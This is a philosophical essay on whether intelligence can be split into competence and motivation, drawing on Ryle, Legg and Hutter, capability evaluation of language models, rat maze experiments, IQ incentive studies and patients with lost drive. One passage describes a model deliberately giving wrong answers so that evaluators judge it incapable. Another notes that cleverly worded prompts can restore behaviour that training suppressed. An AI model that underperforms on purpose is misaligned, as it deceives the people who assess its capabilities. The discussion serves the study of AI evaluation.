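The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) reserves the term "ability" for powers to act. Understanding a French sentence usually isn't an action, so the power to understand French is not an ability in this sense, although the power to speak it is. But "understand" in Ngo's phrase may also cover working out an unfamiliar puzzle, which is an action that takes effort. If a bored child never makes that effort, saying that the child could understand the puzzle already means something like "would understand it if they tried".

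### Knowing how and knowing facts

The modern debate about know-how began with a lecture by the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle, *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945). Ryle argued against the idea that acting intelligently means first considering some truth or rule and then acting on it. He imagined a clever chess player who teaches a stupid opponent every maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises them all but still plays badly, because he doesn't see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it.

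Giving him more rules wouldn't help, because considering rules is itself something people do well or badly. If every intelligent act needed an earlier act of considering rules, that act would need another before it, and nobody could act intelligently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* adds that calculating and following instructions are themselves achievements, which people master through practice and often get wrong.

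Ryle concluded that knowing how is different from knowing facts, and that words like "clever" and "skilful" can be defined in terms of knowing how. This is close to Ngo's definition, but Ryle also held that "there is no gap between intelligence and practice". People exercise their know-how in what they do, and a good chef is someone who cooks well, whether or not they can cite recipes. For Ryle, know-how is still a disposition, so someone can have it without using it, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it.

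One of Ryle's examples is harder to reconcile with Ngo's view. Ryle admitted to filling and lighting his pipe while persuading himself to smoke less. He counted this as a lack of wisdom in conduct, although he knew how to put the pipe away. His list of intelligence words also includes "prudent" and "scrupulous". A burglar can be skilful without being scrupulous, so some of these words describe what a person is inclined to do as well as what they know how to do. Ryle's definition therefore covers more than competence in Ngo's sense.

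In 2001 Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied that knowing how is a kind of knowing facts. They argued from grammar that, just as knowing where the station is requires knowing a fact about its location, someone knows how to play a scale if there is a way of moving their fingers that they know is a way for them to play it. They answered Ryle's regress by denying that people must consider a fact before using it. Someone leaving a room uses their knowledge that turning the knob opens the door, usually without thinking about it.

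A learner can watch a cyclist, know that this is a way to ride a bicycle, and still fall off immediately. Stanley and Williamson said that to know how to ride, the learner must also grasp the way of riding in a practical manner. Critics suspect that this practical grasp is just the ability to ride, which would bring back Ryle's view.

The injured pianist was one of their examples against Ryle. If know-how were an ability, she would have lost it when she lost her arms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the similar case of a retired ski instructor. According to its entry, defenders of Ryle can reply that such people keep the ability in one sense, because they would succeed in suitable circumstances, even if those circumstances never arise. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews suspects that many philosophers had confused knowing how with being able.

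Ngo's distinction doesn't depend on whether know-how is a disposition or knowledge of a fact. If it is knowledge of a fact, having it doesn't imply wanting to act on it. If it is a disposition, a person can have it without exercising it, but then we have to say what would lead them to exercise it.

### Succeeding if one tried

The traditional answer is the conditional analysis of ability, which has its roots in David Hume. It holds that a person is able to do something if and only if they would do it if they tried. The bored child who ticks boxes at random is able to solve the matrices, because they would solve them if they tried. A classmate who can't see the patterns would fail even if they tried, so they lack the ability.

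The analysis also distinguishes between the two players in the Two Coins Game who both say "one" in every round. If they tried to win, the player who has worked out the bias would switch to "two", while the player who thinks the coins are fair would keep saying "one", at least until noticing the bias. Legg and Hutter's formula can't distinguish between them because it has no term for what an agent would do if it tried.

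But a good golfer sometimes misses an easy putt. The golfer tried and failed, so the analysis wrongly implies that the golfer wasn't able to make it. One reply is to distinguish general abilities from specific ones. A trained tennis player miles from any court has the general ability to serve but not the specific ability to serve now. Similarly, the golfer has the general ability to sink easy putts despite missing this one. The philosopher Romy Jaster builds this into her definition of ability, which requires success in a high enough proportion of the relevant situations in which the person intends to act. Testers do something similar when they ask many questions instead of one.

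Keith Lehrer gave a more serious counterexample in 1968. Someone offers him a bowl of sweets that includes small red sugar balls. He has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood, and can't bring himself to choose one. If he chose to take one, he would succeed, since nothing is wrong with his hand. The analysis therefore implies that he is able to take one, but he seems not to be, because he can't try.

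Lehrer's imagined self knows how to pick up a sweet as well as anybody does. Something in his motivation stops him, yet most people would say he is unable to do it. So ability in the ordinary sense can depend on motivation even when know-how doesn't. This matters for Shah's reading of Ngo, on which intelligence is about what a system "could" do. If the child's boredom were as strong as Lehrer's aversion, so that no prize could make the child look at the patterns, people might well stop saying that the child could solve them, though they could still say the child knew how.

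Matthew Mandelkern and colleagues proposed a repair in 2017. On their account, a person can do X if some action is practically available to them and they would do X if they tried to perform that action. This helps with a dancer who stiffens up whenever she tries to dance but dances well if she just tries to follow the music. The account is also meant to imply that Lehrer can't take a red sweet, because no action that ends with one in his hand is available to him. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Mandelkern and colleagues don't define "practically available" in other terms, and availability looks like another form of ability.

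The repair also weakens the link between ability and know-how. Someone who doesn't know the code to a safe could still try to dial 4, 7, 1, and if that happens to be the code, the safe would open. On the repaired analysis, they can open the safe. A definition of intelligence needs a stricter sense of "can", in which the person knows which action to try.

Other philosophers drop the conditional and say that an ability is a disposition to do something when one tries. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, note that in these accounts being "otherwise properly motivated" can take the place of trying, and argue that the accounts inherit some of the conditional analysis's problems.

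All these accounts define ability in terms of trying, or something like it. A person can still have an ability without trying to use it, just as sugar in a dry jar is soluble even though nobody could explain solubility without mentioning a liquid. It is unclear what such a definition implies about something that could never try to do anything.

### Trying without goals

A language model might be able to do a task without trying to do it. The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin adapt the conditional analysis of ability to machine-learning models by using a less demanding sense of "trying", in which a model tries to do a task when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at that task. On their account, the model is capable of the task if, under some set of background conditions, such as a particular wording of the prompt, it reliably succeeds when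 it tries.

Harding and Sharadin suggest a test based on changing the question. Suppose a model answers 57 when someone asks for 23 plus 34. If it is adding, changing 23 to 24 should change the answer, while asking for "the sum of 23 and 34" should not. If the prompt also tells the model to output 57 whatever the question is, the model still gives the right answer to 23 plus 34, but it will give the same answer for 24 plus 34, so it wasn't adding. An evaluator using this test discards the answers that fail and scores the rest. Harding and Sharadin warn that the score becomes less reliable if few answers are left.

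"Trying" here means only that an output serves a particular task. It doesn't require wanting anything or making an effort, since a pocket calculator would pass this test. This is enough for motivation in the broad sense, which is whatever leads a system to apply its competence to a given task, so we can ask about a model's motivation without first deciding whether it has goals.

The test can mislead when a model fails deliberately. Suppose a model works out every sum and then adds 1, so that when asked for 23 plus 34, it answers 58. Its answer changes when the numbers change but not when only the wording does, so it counts as trying to add and getting the sum wrong. An evaluator might conclude that it can't add. Harding and Sharadin's general definition does better, because "giving the sum plus one" predicts the answers more accurately than "adding" does. They accept that such behavioural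 tests are sometimes inadequate and that an evaluator may have to look at what the model computes internally.

Harding and Sharadin's account clearly describes what happens when developers train a chatbot on people's ratings so that it stops producing hate speech. They argue that the model would still succeed if it tried, but that it now tries far less often. They point out that a cleverly worded prompt can bring the behaviour back and that a little further training undoes the change. This is good evidence that training can alter motivation while leaving competence mostly alone. It doesn't show that all later training works this way, and Pachocki and Kaplan disagree about whether it does.

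Harding and Sharadin consider training so effective that no prompt could get the model to try to produce hate speech. The case is like Lehrer's bowl of sweets, because the model might succeed if it tried, but one would want to say that the training had removed the ability. They suggest that the repair from Mandelkern and colleagues could help, and propose measuring what is practically available to a text-only model by the probability that it produces text that would count as carrying out the action.

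This supplies the missing definition of "practically available" and solves the problem of the perfectly trained model, but it brings motivation back into the definition of ability. How likely a model is to write something depends partly on its inclinations. A model that developers have trained to refuse would have fewer actions available, and so less ability, for that reason alone.

### One predictor and two prompts

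Suppose a model has learned only to continue text. When a prompt presents a page of multiplication problems as a teacher's answer key, the model gets 95% of them right. For example, it correctly continues 17 × 24 with 408. When another prompt presents the same problems as the homework of a pupil who is bad at arithmetic, the model writes 398 for that problem and gets only 15% of the page right.

On Harding and Sharadin's account, the model can multiply. Changing "pupil" to "teacher" in the prompt changes the model's answer even though the problem is the same, so the wrong answers weren't directed at multiplying correctly, and the evaluator discards them. Under the teacher's prompt, the answer should change to 432 when 17 becomes 18 and stay the same when the problem is reworded. If it does both, those answers count, and the model needs to succeed reliably in only one set of conditions to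 have the ability.

Requiring the model to try also rules out prompts that make the task too easy. If the prompt includes "17 × 24 = 408", the model could copy the answer. Changing the question while leaving the 408 in place would reveal the copying, because the model would still answer 408.

*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) uses a different definition, on which a model has a capability if its average performance stays significantly above a baseline across many questions and prompts:

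$$\mathbb{E}_{q,\,p}\left[m(\mathcal{M}; q, p)\right] \ge \tau$$

Here $m$ is the score that the model $\mathcal{M}$ gets on question $q$ with prompt $p$, and $\tau$ is the baseline. The result must also hold under small changes in wording. If half the prompts are of each kind, the predictor averages 55%, and if nine in ten are the teacher's, it averages 87%. With a baseline of 70%, it would lack the capability in the first case and have it in the second, although the model is the same. *The Master Key Hypothesis* partly addresses this problem by distinguishing latent capabilities, which a prompt or a small change to the model's internal workings can bring out, from absent ones, which require training. The predictor's ability to multiply would be at least latent.

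The average measures performance, which is useful to somebody who wants to know how the model will do with the prompts people actually write. Harding and Sharadin's definition comes closer to measuring competence, because it excludes occasions when the model was doing something else.

Whether the model is trying depends on the task. It continued a teacher's page as a teacher would and a weak pupil's page as a weak pupil would, so it was trying to predict text both times, and may have done so equally well. But it tried to multiply only when given the teacher's page.

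Harding and Sharadin think that a few worked examples help a model partly by getting it to attempt the right task, whereas asking it to reason step by step makes it more likely to succeed at a task it is already attempting. Both effects raise the score, so we can't tell from a higher score which effect a new prompt has had.

### Knowledge that can heal or harm

Aristotle argued that people keep their abilities when they are not using them. In Book Theta of the *Metaphysics*, he rejects the Megarian philosophers' view that a thing has a power only while it is using it. On their view, a builder who stops work can no longer build. Aristotle objects that the builder would then have to regain the skill the moment work resumed, and that people would go blind whenever they shut their eyes.

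He then divides powers into those that involve reason and those that don't. Fire can only heat, and it must do so whenever it touches something that can be heated and nothing interferes. Medical knowledge can produce either health or disease, because understanding what makes a body healthy includes understanding what the absence of health would be. For example, a doctor who knows how much of a drug will cure a patient also has a good idea of how much will kill the patient.

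A power of this kind can't operate automatically. If it did, the doctor would have to heal and harm the same patient at once, which is impossible. Aristotle concludes that something else, desire or choice, must settle which of the two happens.

This is a good argument for separating competence from motivation in principle. The doctor uses the same knowledge to heal and to poison, so the knowledge can't by itself explain which one he does. The separation also explains why Socrates' Hippias, who knows his sums, can lie about them so reliably. But Aristotle himself points out limits to this separation. He thinks medicine is primarily knowledge of health and only secondarily of disease, so it is not quite equally a capacity to heal and to harm. He also observes that people acquire skills such as flute-playing by practising them, so the player must have wanted to play, or someone must have made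 them practise, before there was any skill to leave unused.

The argument doesn't apply to one kind of intelligence, practical wisdom. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle remarks that in an art, someone who makes a mistake on purpose is better than someone who makes it by accident, but that the reverse is true in practical wisdom. A grammarian who misspells a word as a joke is still a good grammarian, while a person who knowingly acts badly is less wise for it. Ryle's smoker is unwise in this sense. Competence can therefore be separated from motivation if "intelligent" means "skilled", but not if it means "wise", because wanting the right things is part of being wise.

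Aristotle's argument also leaves open how often people are able to do a task but don't want to do it. Something other than knowledge must determine what the doctor does, but learning medicine might still tend to make people want to heal.

### Does understanding need a visible effect?

Ngo's definition relies on the word "understand", and Legg and Hutter doubted that this word adds anything to a definition of intelligence. They raised this doubt in response to two well-known arguments against judging minds by behaviour alone.

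Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a table. It could pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging text with both, yet it seems to have no intelligence. The table would be too large to build. At Shannon's estimate of one bit per character, there are about $2^{1000}$, or $10^{301}$, plausible conversations of a thousand characters, while the observable universe contains about $10^{80}$ atoms. Legg and Hutter reply that if a machine succeeds in a huge range of environments, it makes no difference to them whether it uses a clever algorithm or an enormous table.

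Harding and Sharadin come surprisingly close to agreeing. They imagine a man called Kevin who seems able to tell Ming vases from forgeries but has only memorised the labels of vases he has seen. Kevin can't detect forgeries, because he couldn't judge a new vase. But if he had memorised every Ming vase there is, they think it would be fair to say that he could detect forgeries by using his memory. On this view, the problem with ordinary memorisation is that it has gaps, which Block's table does not have.

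John Searle imagines a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and following a rulebook for answering Chinese messages. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word. Legg and Hutter answer that understanding matters to them only as far as it affects measurable performance. If it has no measurable effect, they write, "it is not even clear to us how to define 'understanding'". If it does affect performance in some well-defined situation, their score covers that situation and so already partly measures understanding.

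This is a strong reply to Searle, whose room behaves exactly as if it understood. It works less well against Ngo, whose bored child understands the patterns but doesn't give good answers. Someone who only wants the messages answered can ignore what goes on in the room and lose nothing. But someone who treats the bored child like a classmate who can't see the patterns may badly mispredict how the child will do later.

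The child's understanding also has a good definition in terms of its effects, namely that it would lead to success if the child tried. Legg and Hutter's score already covers environments in which the child would try, but not changes to the agent itself, such as further training of a model.

In the discussion of *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo preferred a cognitive definition, based on processes such as planning, to a behavioural one, even if both ranked every agent in the same order. Linch agreed that the cognitive definition would plausibly be more useful, but cared mainly about cases where the rankings would differ.

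Linch complained that a score based on outcomes makes greater intelligence better for an agent by definition. Ngo replied that if extra memory or computing power really did make an agent do worse overall, one could just accept that this usually valuable trait had made the agent less intelligent, unless someone had picked the environments to get that result. Ngo was therefore willing to rank agents by their behaviour, and wanted the cognitive definition for some other purpose.

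Separating competence from goals is probably most useful for explaining performance. Suppose a look-up table and a program that plans ahead play a game equally well. Doubling the computer's speed might let the planner search further and find better moves, while the table would give the same moves sooner. If the rules changed, the planner could apply its search to the new rules, but somebody would have to rewrite the table. A score that covered all these situations would record the differences once they appeared, but a description of how each program works would let an engineer predict them in advance. The description might also show that a losing program had found the winning move and rejected it.

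Linch expected a cognitive definition to come with "a bit of an elegance tax", which is probably an understatement. Legg and Hutter can state theirs in one line and apply it to anything that acts. A cognitive definition needs a list of processes and a way of recognising them in a brain or a program, and a list based on people might leave out a machine that solves problems in some other way. Ngo hadn't yet written about such a definition in much detail, but told Linch that doing so was a high priority.

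## Do experiments on people and animals separate ability from motivation?

If someone can know how to do a task without doing it, changing only the motive should change performance. Psychologists have tried this by putting food in a maze and by paying people to do well on IQ tests. Neurologists have also described patients who lost nearly all their drive after brain damage but could still do difficult things when asked.

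### Rats that already knew the way

Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran the best-known of the animal experiments at the University of California in 1930. They ran three groups of hungry rats through a maze once a day and counted each rat's wrong turns, according to Tufts University's *Discovery of the Learning/Performance distinction*. One group always found food at the end, another never did, and the third found food only from day 11 onwards.

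Macmillan's *Latent Learning* reports that the rats that always got food made steadily fewer errors, while those that never got any improved only a little over 17 days. The third group also got no food for the first ten days. On day 12 its errors fell sharply, to the level of the always-fed group. Macmillan adds that these rats went on to run the maze as fast as the always-fed ones or faster.

The rats in the third group first found food at the end of their run on day 11, so day 12 was the first time they had a reason to hurry. By then they had finished one rewarded run, while the always-fed rats had finished eleven. The always-fed rats had improved gradually, so one rewarded run is very unlikely to have taught the third group the whole maze. The third group must have learned most of the layout during the ten days without food, though little of that learning showed in their error counts at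 the time.

Psychologists call this latent learning. It was hard to reconcile with Edward Thorndike's law of effect, which says that animals learn to do something because a reward follows. Tolman and Honzik concluded that the rats had learned the layout without a reward but didn't use this knowledge until it became worthwhile.

Critics answered that the third group may have had rewards other than food. Getting out of the maze and back to the home cage is probably pleasant for a rat, which would explain why even the never-fed rats improved slightly. Rats may also enjoy exploring. In 1950 Harry Harlow reported that monkeys worked at mechanical puzzles, and got better at them, without food rewards. These objections weaken the claim that the rats learned without any reward much more than the claim that they knew more than they showed, because whatever small rewards they had before day 11 were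 not enough to make them use what they knew.

Clark Hull, one of the leading behaviourists of the time, eventually built the distinction into his own theory. In his 1943 version, a bigger reward produced a stronger habit. By 1952 he had moved the size of the reward out of the habit and into a separate term. Leaving out some smaller factors, the later theory has the form:

$$\text{tendency to respond} = \text{habit} \times \text{drive} \times \text{incentive}$$

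An animal with a strong habit and no incentive does nothing, just like an animal that has learned nothing. Hull's equation has separate terms for what the animal has learned and what makes it act, while Legg and Hutter's formula includes only the resulting performance.

The third group's knowledge would still raise its score under their formula, because the environments the formula covers include a maze in which food appears on day 11.

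### Failing a task or not knowing what it is

Legg and Hutter warn that an animal may do badly on a test because it never found out what the task was, and that warning applies to this maze too. For ten days the experimenters counted errors on a task that the third group had no way of knowing about. The rats had plenty of drive, because they were hungry, but they had no reason to think the far end of the maze was worth reaching. So the experiment separates knowledge from performance, but the rats lacked an incentive rather than turning down food they knew about.

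Kenneth Spence and Ronald Lippitt came closer to that case in 1940. They ran rats through a Y-shaped maze with food at the end of one arm and water at the end of the other, and let them eat and drink all they wanted before each session. They then made some of the rats hungry and others thirsty. On the next run, the hungry rats tended to choose the arm with the food and the thirsty ones the arm with the water, which showed that they had learned where the food and water were before they wanted either. The effect is not very dependable, though. When experimenters trained rats that were already thirsty, the rats often failed to learn where the food was, perhaps because they were too intent on the water.

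Comparing different species is harder still. Legg and Hutter note that the people who design the tests may build in assumptions that suit human senses, movements and motives. For instance, rats learn some relationships much more easily by smell, so a test that relies on sight could make them look slow. Motivation is also hard to match across species, because nobody knows how many food pellets would motivate a rat as much as a worm motivates a fish.

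In the 1960s, the psychologist M. E. Bitterman suggested testing each species at many levels of hunger and with many sizes of reward, rather than trying to make two species equally hungry. If fish do worse than rats at every level, a lack of motivation is probably not the reason. This is a practical way to estimate competence from performance, but it only works if the animal really wants some of the rewards.

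### Paying people for IQ points

Someone testing people can explain the task to them, so the main remaining concern is motivation. Intelligence tests start with easy questions to keep people's spirits up, and the manual for one of Wechsler's children's scales tells the examiner to encourage a child who gives up by saying "Just try it". If this works, everyone is already trying hard, and paying them should make little difference to their scores.

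Duckworth and colleagues tested that assumption in a 2011 meta-analysis, which pooled the results of experiments that had randomly assigned people to take an IQ test either in the normal way or with a material reward for doing well. Across 46 samples totaling 2,008 people, incentives raised scores by an average of 0.64 standard deviations. That is nearly 10 points on most IQ scales, where one standard deviation is 15 points. Leaving out the three samples with the largest effects reduced the average to 0.51.

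The gain from rewards was much larger in samples that scored lower without them. It was 0.94 standard deviations in samples with an average IQ below 100 and 0.26 in the others. Penn Today's *What role does motivation play in IQ testing?* (2011) put these gains at almost fifteen IQ points and about four. Larger rewards also seemed to work much better. The largest raised scores by 1.63 standard deviations, while the effect of the smallest was not clearly different from zero.

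Duckworth and colleagues sensibly concluded from this pattern that a high score is good evidence of both intelligence and effort, because it requires both. A low score is harder to interpret, because the person may lack ability or may not have tried, as in the extreme case of a bored child who ticks boxes at random.

In a second study, observers watched fifteen minutes of video of each of 251 adolescent boys taking an IQ test and rated how hard he was trying. The researchers followed the boys into early adulthood. Using a statistical model, they estimated that intelligence accounted for about 81% of the variation in IQ scores, and the traits behind effort, such as competitiveness or compliance with authority, for about 9%. The table shows how much of the variation in four outcomes each factor explained.

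| Outcome | IQ score | Intelligence without the effort traits | Effort traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| School performance | 40.1% | 31.0% | 9.2% |
| Years of education | 15.2% | 11.1% | 4.9% |
| Employment | 5.0% | 1.6% | 8.1% |
| Criminal convictions by age 26 | 3.2% | 0.5% | 5.2% |

Intelligence mattered most for schooling, but the effort traits explained more of the differences in employment and convictions, as Wechsler would have expected. One weakness is that the observers may have judged success as well as effort, since a boy who keeps getting answers right probably looks more engaged than one who is stuck.

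### The retraction

In May 2025 Duckworth and two of her co-authors retracted the paper because its meta-analysis had included work by a fraudulent researcher, Stephen Breuning. He had reported in 1978 that prizes such as record albums, sports tickets and portable radios raised IQ scores. In 1987 the US National Institute of Mental Health found that he had repeatedly fabricated results in other research. His 1978 paper was not part of that investigation and was not retracted until December 2024. Retraction Watch's *More than three decades after misconduct ruling* (2025) quotes the psychologist Russell Warne, who had alerted Duckworth and the journal, as saying that Breuning's data significantly influenced the meta-analysis.

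Without those data the average effect was smaller but still statistically significant. However, all four tests for publication bias now found it, whereas only one had in 2011, according to Retraction Watch's *IQ study retracted in fallout from decades-old misconduct report* (2025). Studies that find an effect are more likely to be published than studies that find none, so the published average is too high. Correcting for this bias lowered the estimate to 0.16 standard deviations, a little over two IQ points, which was no longer clearly different from zero.

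Breuning's data probably distorted the result for people with lower scores the most. His subjects were pupils in special education classes and his prizes were generous, so his data would have inflated both that result and the one for large rewards. According to the retraction notice, the study of the 251 boys needed no correction, although the authors withdrew the whole article.

Timothy Bates and Gilles Gignac had already reached a similar figure with new experiments in 2022. In three experiments with about 1,200 adults in total, they found that payment raised scores by 0.17 standard deviations, or about 2.5 points. None of the experiments produced a statistically significant effect by itself, and larger payments did not raise scores more than smaller ones. In an earlier experiment, reported in Gignac's *A moderate financial incentive can increase effort* (2018), 99 adults took a set of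 tests both with and without payment. The adults reported trying harder when paid, but their scores did not rise significantly.

People who say they tried hard on a test tend to score higher. The correlation is about 0.28, so effort would account for roughly 8% of the variance in scores if it caused the whole correlation. Bates (2025), in *Is trying harder enough*, argues that much of the correlation arises because people who feel a test went well conclude that they tried hard. Before a short reasoning test, he asked 393 adults how hard they intended to try, and afterwards he asked them how hard they had tried. The first answers correlated with their scores at 0.03 and the second at 0.24.

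Bates then offered half of a group of 500 adults an extra £2 if they improved on their first score in a paper-folding test, which asks people to picture where the holes will be when a punched sheet is unfolded. He estimated the effect of effort by, in essence, dividing the payment's effect on scores by its effect on intended effort. For example, if a payment raised effort by 0.2 standard deviations and scores by 0.02, one standard deviation of effort would raise scores by 0.1. The £2 offer made people intend to try harder, but the estimated effect of effort on scores was only 0.04. In a repeat with 1,237 people, the estimate was 0.27, with a margin of error from -0.07 to 0.62.

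Bates concludes that effort has little or no effect on cognitive scores. The larger experiment doesn't justify a conclusion that strong, because an effect of 0.62 would be worth about nine IQ points. The payment changed effort only slightly, and dividing by that small change magnifies any uncertainty in the result. The experiment also tests whether people who are already trying can do better by trying harder, since all the participants had signed up for paid online studies and presumably few were answering at random.

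Moderate effort may be enough to show most of what a person can do, with extra effort adding very little. That would fit the small effects of payment, and a child who makes no effort would still score far below their ability. We can also learn little about children from the adult experiments. Gignac points out that only two of the 46 samples in the 2011 meta-analysis were adults.

The 2011 figures suggested that a lack of motivation lowered the average test-taker's score by nearly ten points, while the later ones suggest two or three at most. If the later figures are right, IQ tests come fairly close to measuring competence separately from motivation in people who cooperate, because an ordinary test with an encouraging examiner already removes most of motivation's influence.

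### People who act only when asked

Some brain injuries change motivation much more than a few extra pounds do. In the 1980s the French neurologist Dominique Laplane and his colleagues began to describe patients who did almost nothing unless prompted. The first was a young man who had developed brain damage after a wasp sting. *Pure psychic akinesia with bilateral lesions of basal ganglia* (Laplane, Baulac and colleagues, 1984) describes three patients who had little or no difficulty moving. They became more active when someone stimulated them, and their intellectual capacities were normal. All three had damage on both sides of the brain in the basal ganglia, a group of deep structures that help to start and regulate actions.

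Left alone, such patients may sit in a chair or lie on a bed all day. Laplane and Dubois (2001), in *Auto-Activation Deficit*, report that many describe their minds as empty when nobody is talking to them. Baars's review *Empty mind* (2002) quotes several of their cases. One man stood for 45 minutes with his hands on a lawn mower, unable to begin, until his son told him to move. A businessman who did almost nothing all day could play high-level bridge when somebody got him started. Bridge players must remember which cards have been played, work out who holds the rest and plan several tricks ahead, so he had kept a good deal of competence.

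*Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* (Habib, 2004) describes a 60-year-old university professor who used to start work at three in the morning. After small strokes on both sides of the brain, he lost interest in nearly everything. He would sit silently in front of the neurologist until the first question came, then answer it briefly and appropriately. When asked what he had been thinking about while he waited, he always answered, "Nothing." He was not sad, anxious or bored, so depression doesn't explain his condition. It lasted throughout seven years of follow-up, during which his memory was intact and his general intellectual level was high.

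Another patient in Habib's article, a 19-year-old woman with carbon monoxide poisoning, sat down on a village bench one morning for a short rest and was still there after sunset. On another day she got badly sunburnt because she didn't move when the shade of her umbrella did, though she clearly understood what shade was for.

A hand-grip experiment shows more precisely what such patients have lost. Schmidt and colleagues (2008), in *Disconnecting force from money*, compared thirteen of them with thirteen unmedicated people with Parkinson's disease. In one task the experimenters told people how hard to squeeze, and both groups did equally well. In the other, people could win different sums of money depending on how hard they squeezed. Both groups reacted to the money, as measured by tiny changes in sweating, but only the people with Parkinson's squeezed harder when there was more to win.

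These patients could squeeze, and the prospect of money still affected them, but it no longer changed what they did. In terms of the separate goal system that Legg and Hutter sketched, the reward signal arrived but did not produce the usual response. Because squeezing does not test intelligence, the evidence about intelligence has to come from the bridge-playing and the clinical tests.

The clinical test results don't clearly support the word "pure" in Laplane's title. The professor did very badly on the Wisconsin card sorting test, in which people have to work out a hidden rule for sorting cards when they are told only whether each choice was right. After 50 attempts he hadn't found the first rule. This may show a loss of reasoning ability, but the test can't distinguish that from a lack of spontaneous thought. The examiner doesn't suggest any rules to try, so a person who rarely has a thought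 unprompted would struggle even if they could follow every step of the reasoning.

*Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* notes that the syndrome often comes with problems in planning and controlling thought, though not in every patient. Prompting doesn't always work. The syndrome is also an uncommon result of this kind of damage. According to *The behavioural and motor consequences of focal lesions of the basal ganglia* (1994), a review of 240 published cases, a severe loss of initiative followed 28% of injuries to the caudate nucleus and 10% of injuries to the lentiform nucleus, both parts of the basal ganglia. Doctors may also be more likely to publish cases with the most dramatic contrast between intelligence and inactivity.

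Still, a few clear cases are enough to show that people can lose motivation without a matching loss of ability. Habib cites a 58-year-old travelling salesman who became passive and indifferent after two small strokes in the thalamus, which is connected to the same circuit. At first his memory and abstract reasoning were also impaired. They gradually recovered over the next twelve months, but his drive did not. If his inactivity had been only a symptom of poor reasoning, it should have improved too.

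How well these patients perform depends heavily on whether someone prompts them. The professor would probably do almost as well as before on most of an IQ test, because the examiner supplies every question. He would do very badly in a job with no one to prompt him, and his score on Legg and Hutter's measure would fall with every environment where he had to start on his own. That lower score would be more useful to a family deciding whether he could live alone, but a neurologist working out what the strokes had damaged would need to know that he could still answer the questions.

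But a prompt is itself a kind of motivation, in the broad sense, so the examiner supplied some of the motivation the patients lacked. No experiment can avoid this, but the tests can still show that the patients already had the ability, because a question from the neurologist could not have taught the professor his subject.

### Motives during learning

The professor had learned that subject while getting up at three in the morning to work on it, and the businessman presumably learned bridge because he enjoyed it. Both kept their competence after losing the motives that had helped produce it. This supports Aristotle's view that people acquire a skill by practising and keep it when they are not using it.

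Even the animals that learned without food had some reason to move. Tolman and Honzik's rats were hungry and may have been curious. Spence and Lippitt's rats were neither hungry nor thirsty, but the experimenters put them in a cage with other rats after each run, and this company was apparently enough to keep them running. The adults Bates paid had been through years of schooling, during which parents and teachers made them do the work.

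None of these experiments shows a person or an animal becoming competent without any motive, and it is hard to see how one could. An animal that wanted nothing would not explore the maze. A patient whose mind is empty between questions might learn a new card game if somebody prompted every move, but the prompts would take the place of the interest or ambition that motivates other people.

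## Can a system pursue a goal and be bad at reaching it?

Habib's professor kept most of his abilities but lost his drive. The opposite, strong drive with little ability, is more common, as in a keen beginner at chess. If motivation is separate from competence, we should be able to tell that the beginner wants to win even though she never wins.

Adam Shimi, whose comment preserves Ngo's deleted wording, liked the split between understanding and motivation for this reason. Shimi took motivation to mean goal-directedness, the degree to which a system uses its abilities to pursue a goal, and thought it separate from competence "in principle". But Shimi added that a system probably needs some minimum competence before anyone can detect its goal-directedness from behaviour alone.

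### AlphaGo against AlphaZero

Shimi (2020) had made a longer case for the separation a few months earlier. *Focus* starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which treats a system as having goals when that helps to predict what it will do. Shimi accepts this but objects when people assume the prediction must be that the system will reach its goal. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, looks like a system trying to win because it usually wins. It would consistently lose to the stronger AlphaZero, but it would be odd to say that it had stopped trying to win.

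Shimi therefore proposed measuring "focus", meaning how much a system is trying to achieve a given goal. The first step is to write a reward function that gives 1 wherever the goal is met and 0 everywhere else. The second is to train agents on that reward and collect all of them, including half-trained ones that still perform badly. They all count as aiming at the goal because the reward shaped them. The third is to measure how far the system's behaviour is from this collection, with a smaller distance meaning greater focus.

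Including half-trained agents allows a bad player to score well on focus, but it also brings back what Shimi calls "the ghost of competence". An untrained agent behaves however its programmer set it up, so if the collection includes untrained agents, every possible behaviour has maximal focus on every goal. To prevent this, Shimi suggested requiring enough training to update the agent's estimate of every state at least once.

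Joe Collman replied that an agent that had visited every state in Go would already be extremely capable. Rohin Shah gave the example of someone who wants sweet things and bites into an unfamiliar fruit that turns out to be bitter. Agents that had already tried every fruit wouldn't do that, so this person's ignorance would count as a lack of focus under the measure. Shimi gave up the condition without a good replacement. The post's case for the distinction is convincing, but its measure still depends on competence.

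### The beginner and the random mover

If a chess beginner and a program that picks legal moves at random each play ten games against a grandmaster and lose them all, the results don't show which of them was trying to win.

Their moves can distinguish a chess beginner from a player that moves at random. Suppose a tester gives each of them ten positions, each with thirty legal moves, one of which is checkmate. The beginner finds six of the checkmates. The random mover has a 1 in 30 chance of finding each one, so it would find six or more only about once in four million tests.

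The beginner's mistakes also differ from the random mover's. She may lose her queen because she was using it to attack a rook and didn't notice a bishop. A commenter on *Focus* suggested testing an agent by showing it a better way and seeing whether the agent uses it. If a coach points out the bishop, the beginner will move her queen to safety, while the random mover will keep moving at random.

Both tests require some competence. A chess player who learned the rules an hour ago and can't yet recognise a checkmate may want very much to win, but her moves could look random to any statistical test. Her wish to win might still show away from the board, for instance if she asked for lessons. A program that only outputs chess moves gives no other evidence of its goal. So the minimum competence Shimi had in mind depends on how much of a system's behaviour we can observe.

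In *Focus*, Shimi also considered a stronger possibility, that some competence may be necessary to have goal-directedness, not just to show it. Shimi wrote that if someone plays badly enough, it becomes debatable whether they are even trying to win. The woman who asks for lessons is a counterexample, at least for people, because she is clearly trying.

### Reading a goal from behaviour

In the goals and agency chapter of *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo gives several reasons not to define goals by behaviour. Expected-utility theory describes an agent as maximising the expected value of a utility function, but practically any behaviour, even the random mover's, fits some utility function.

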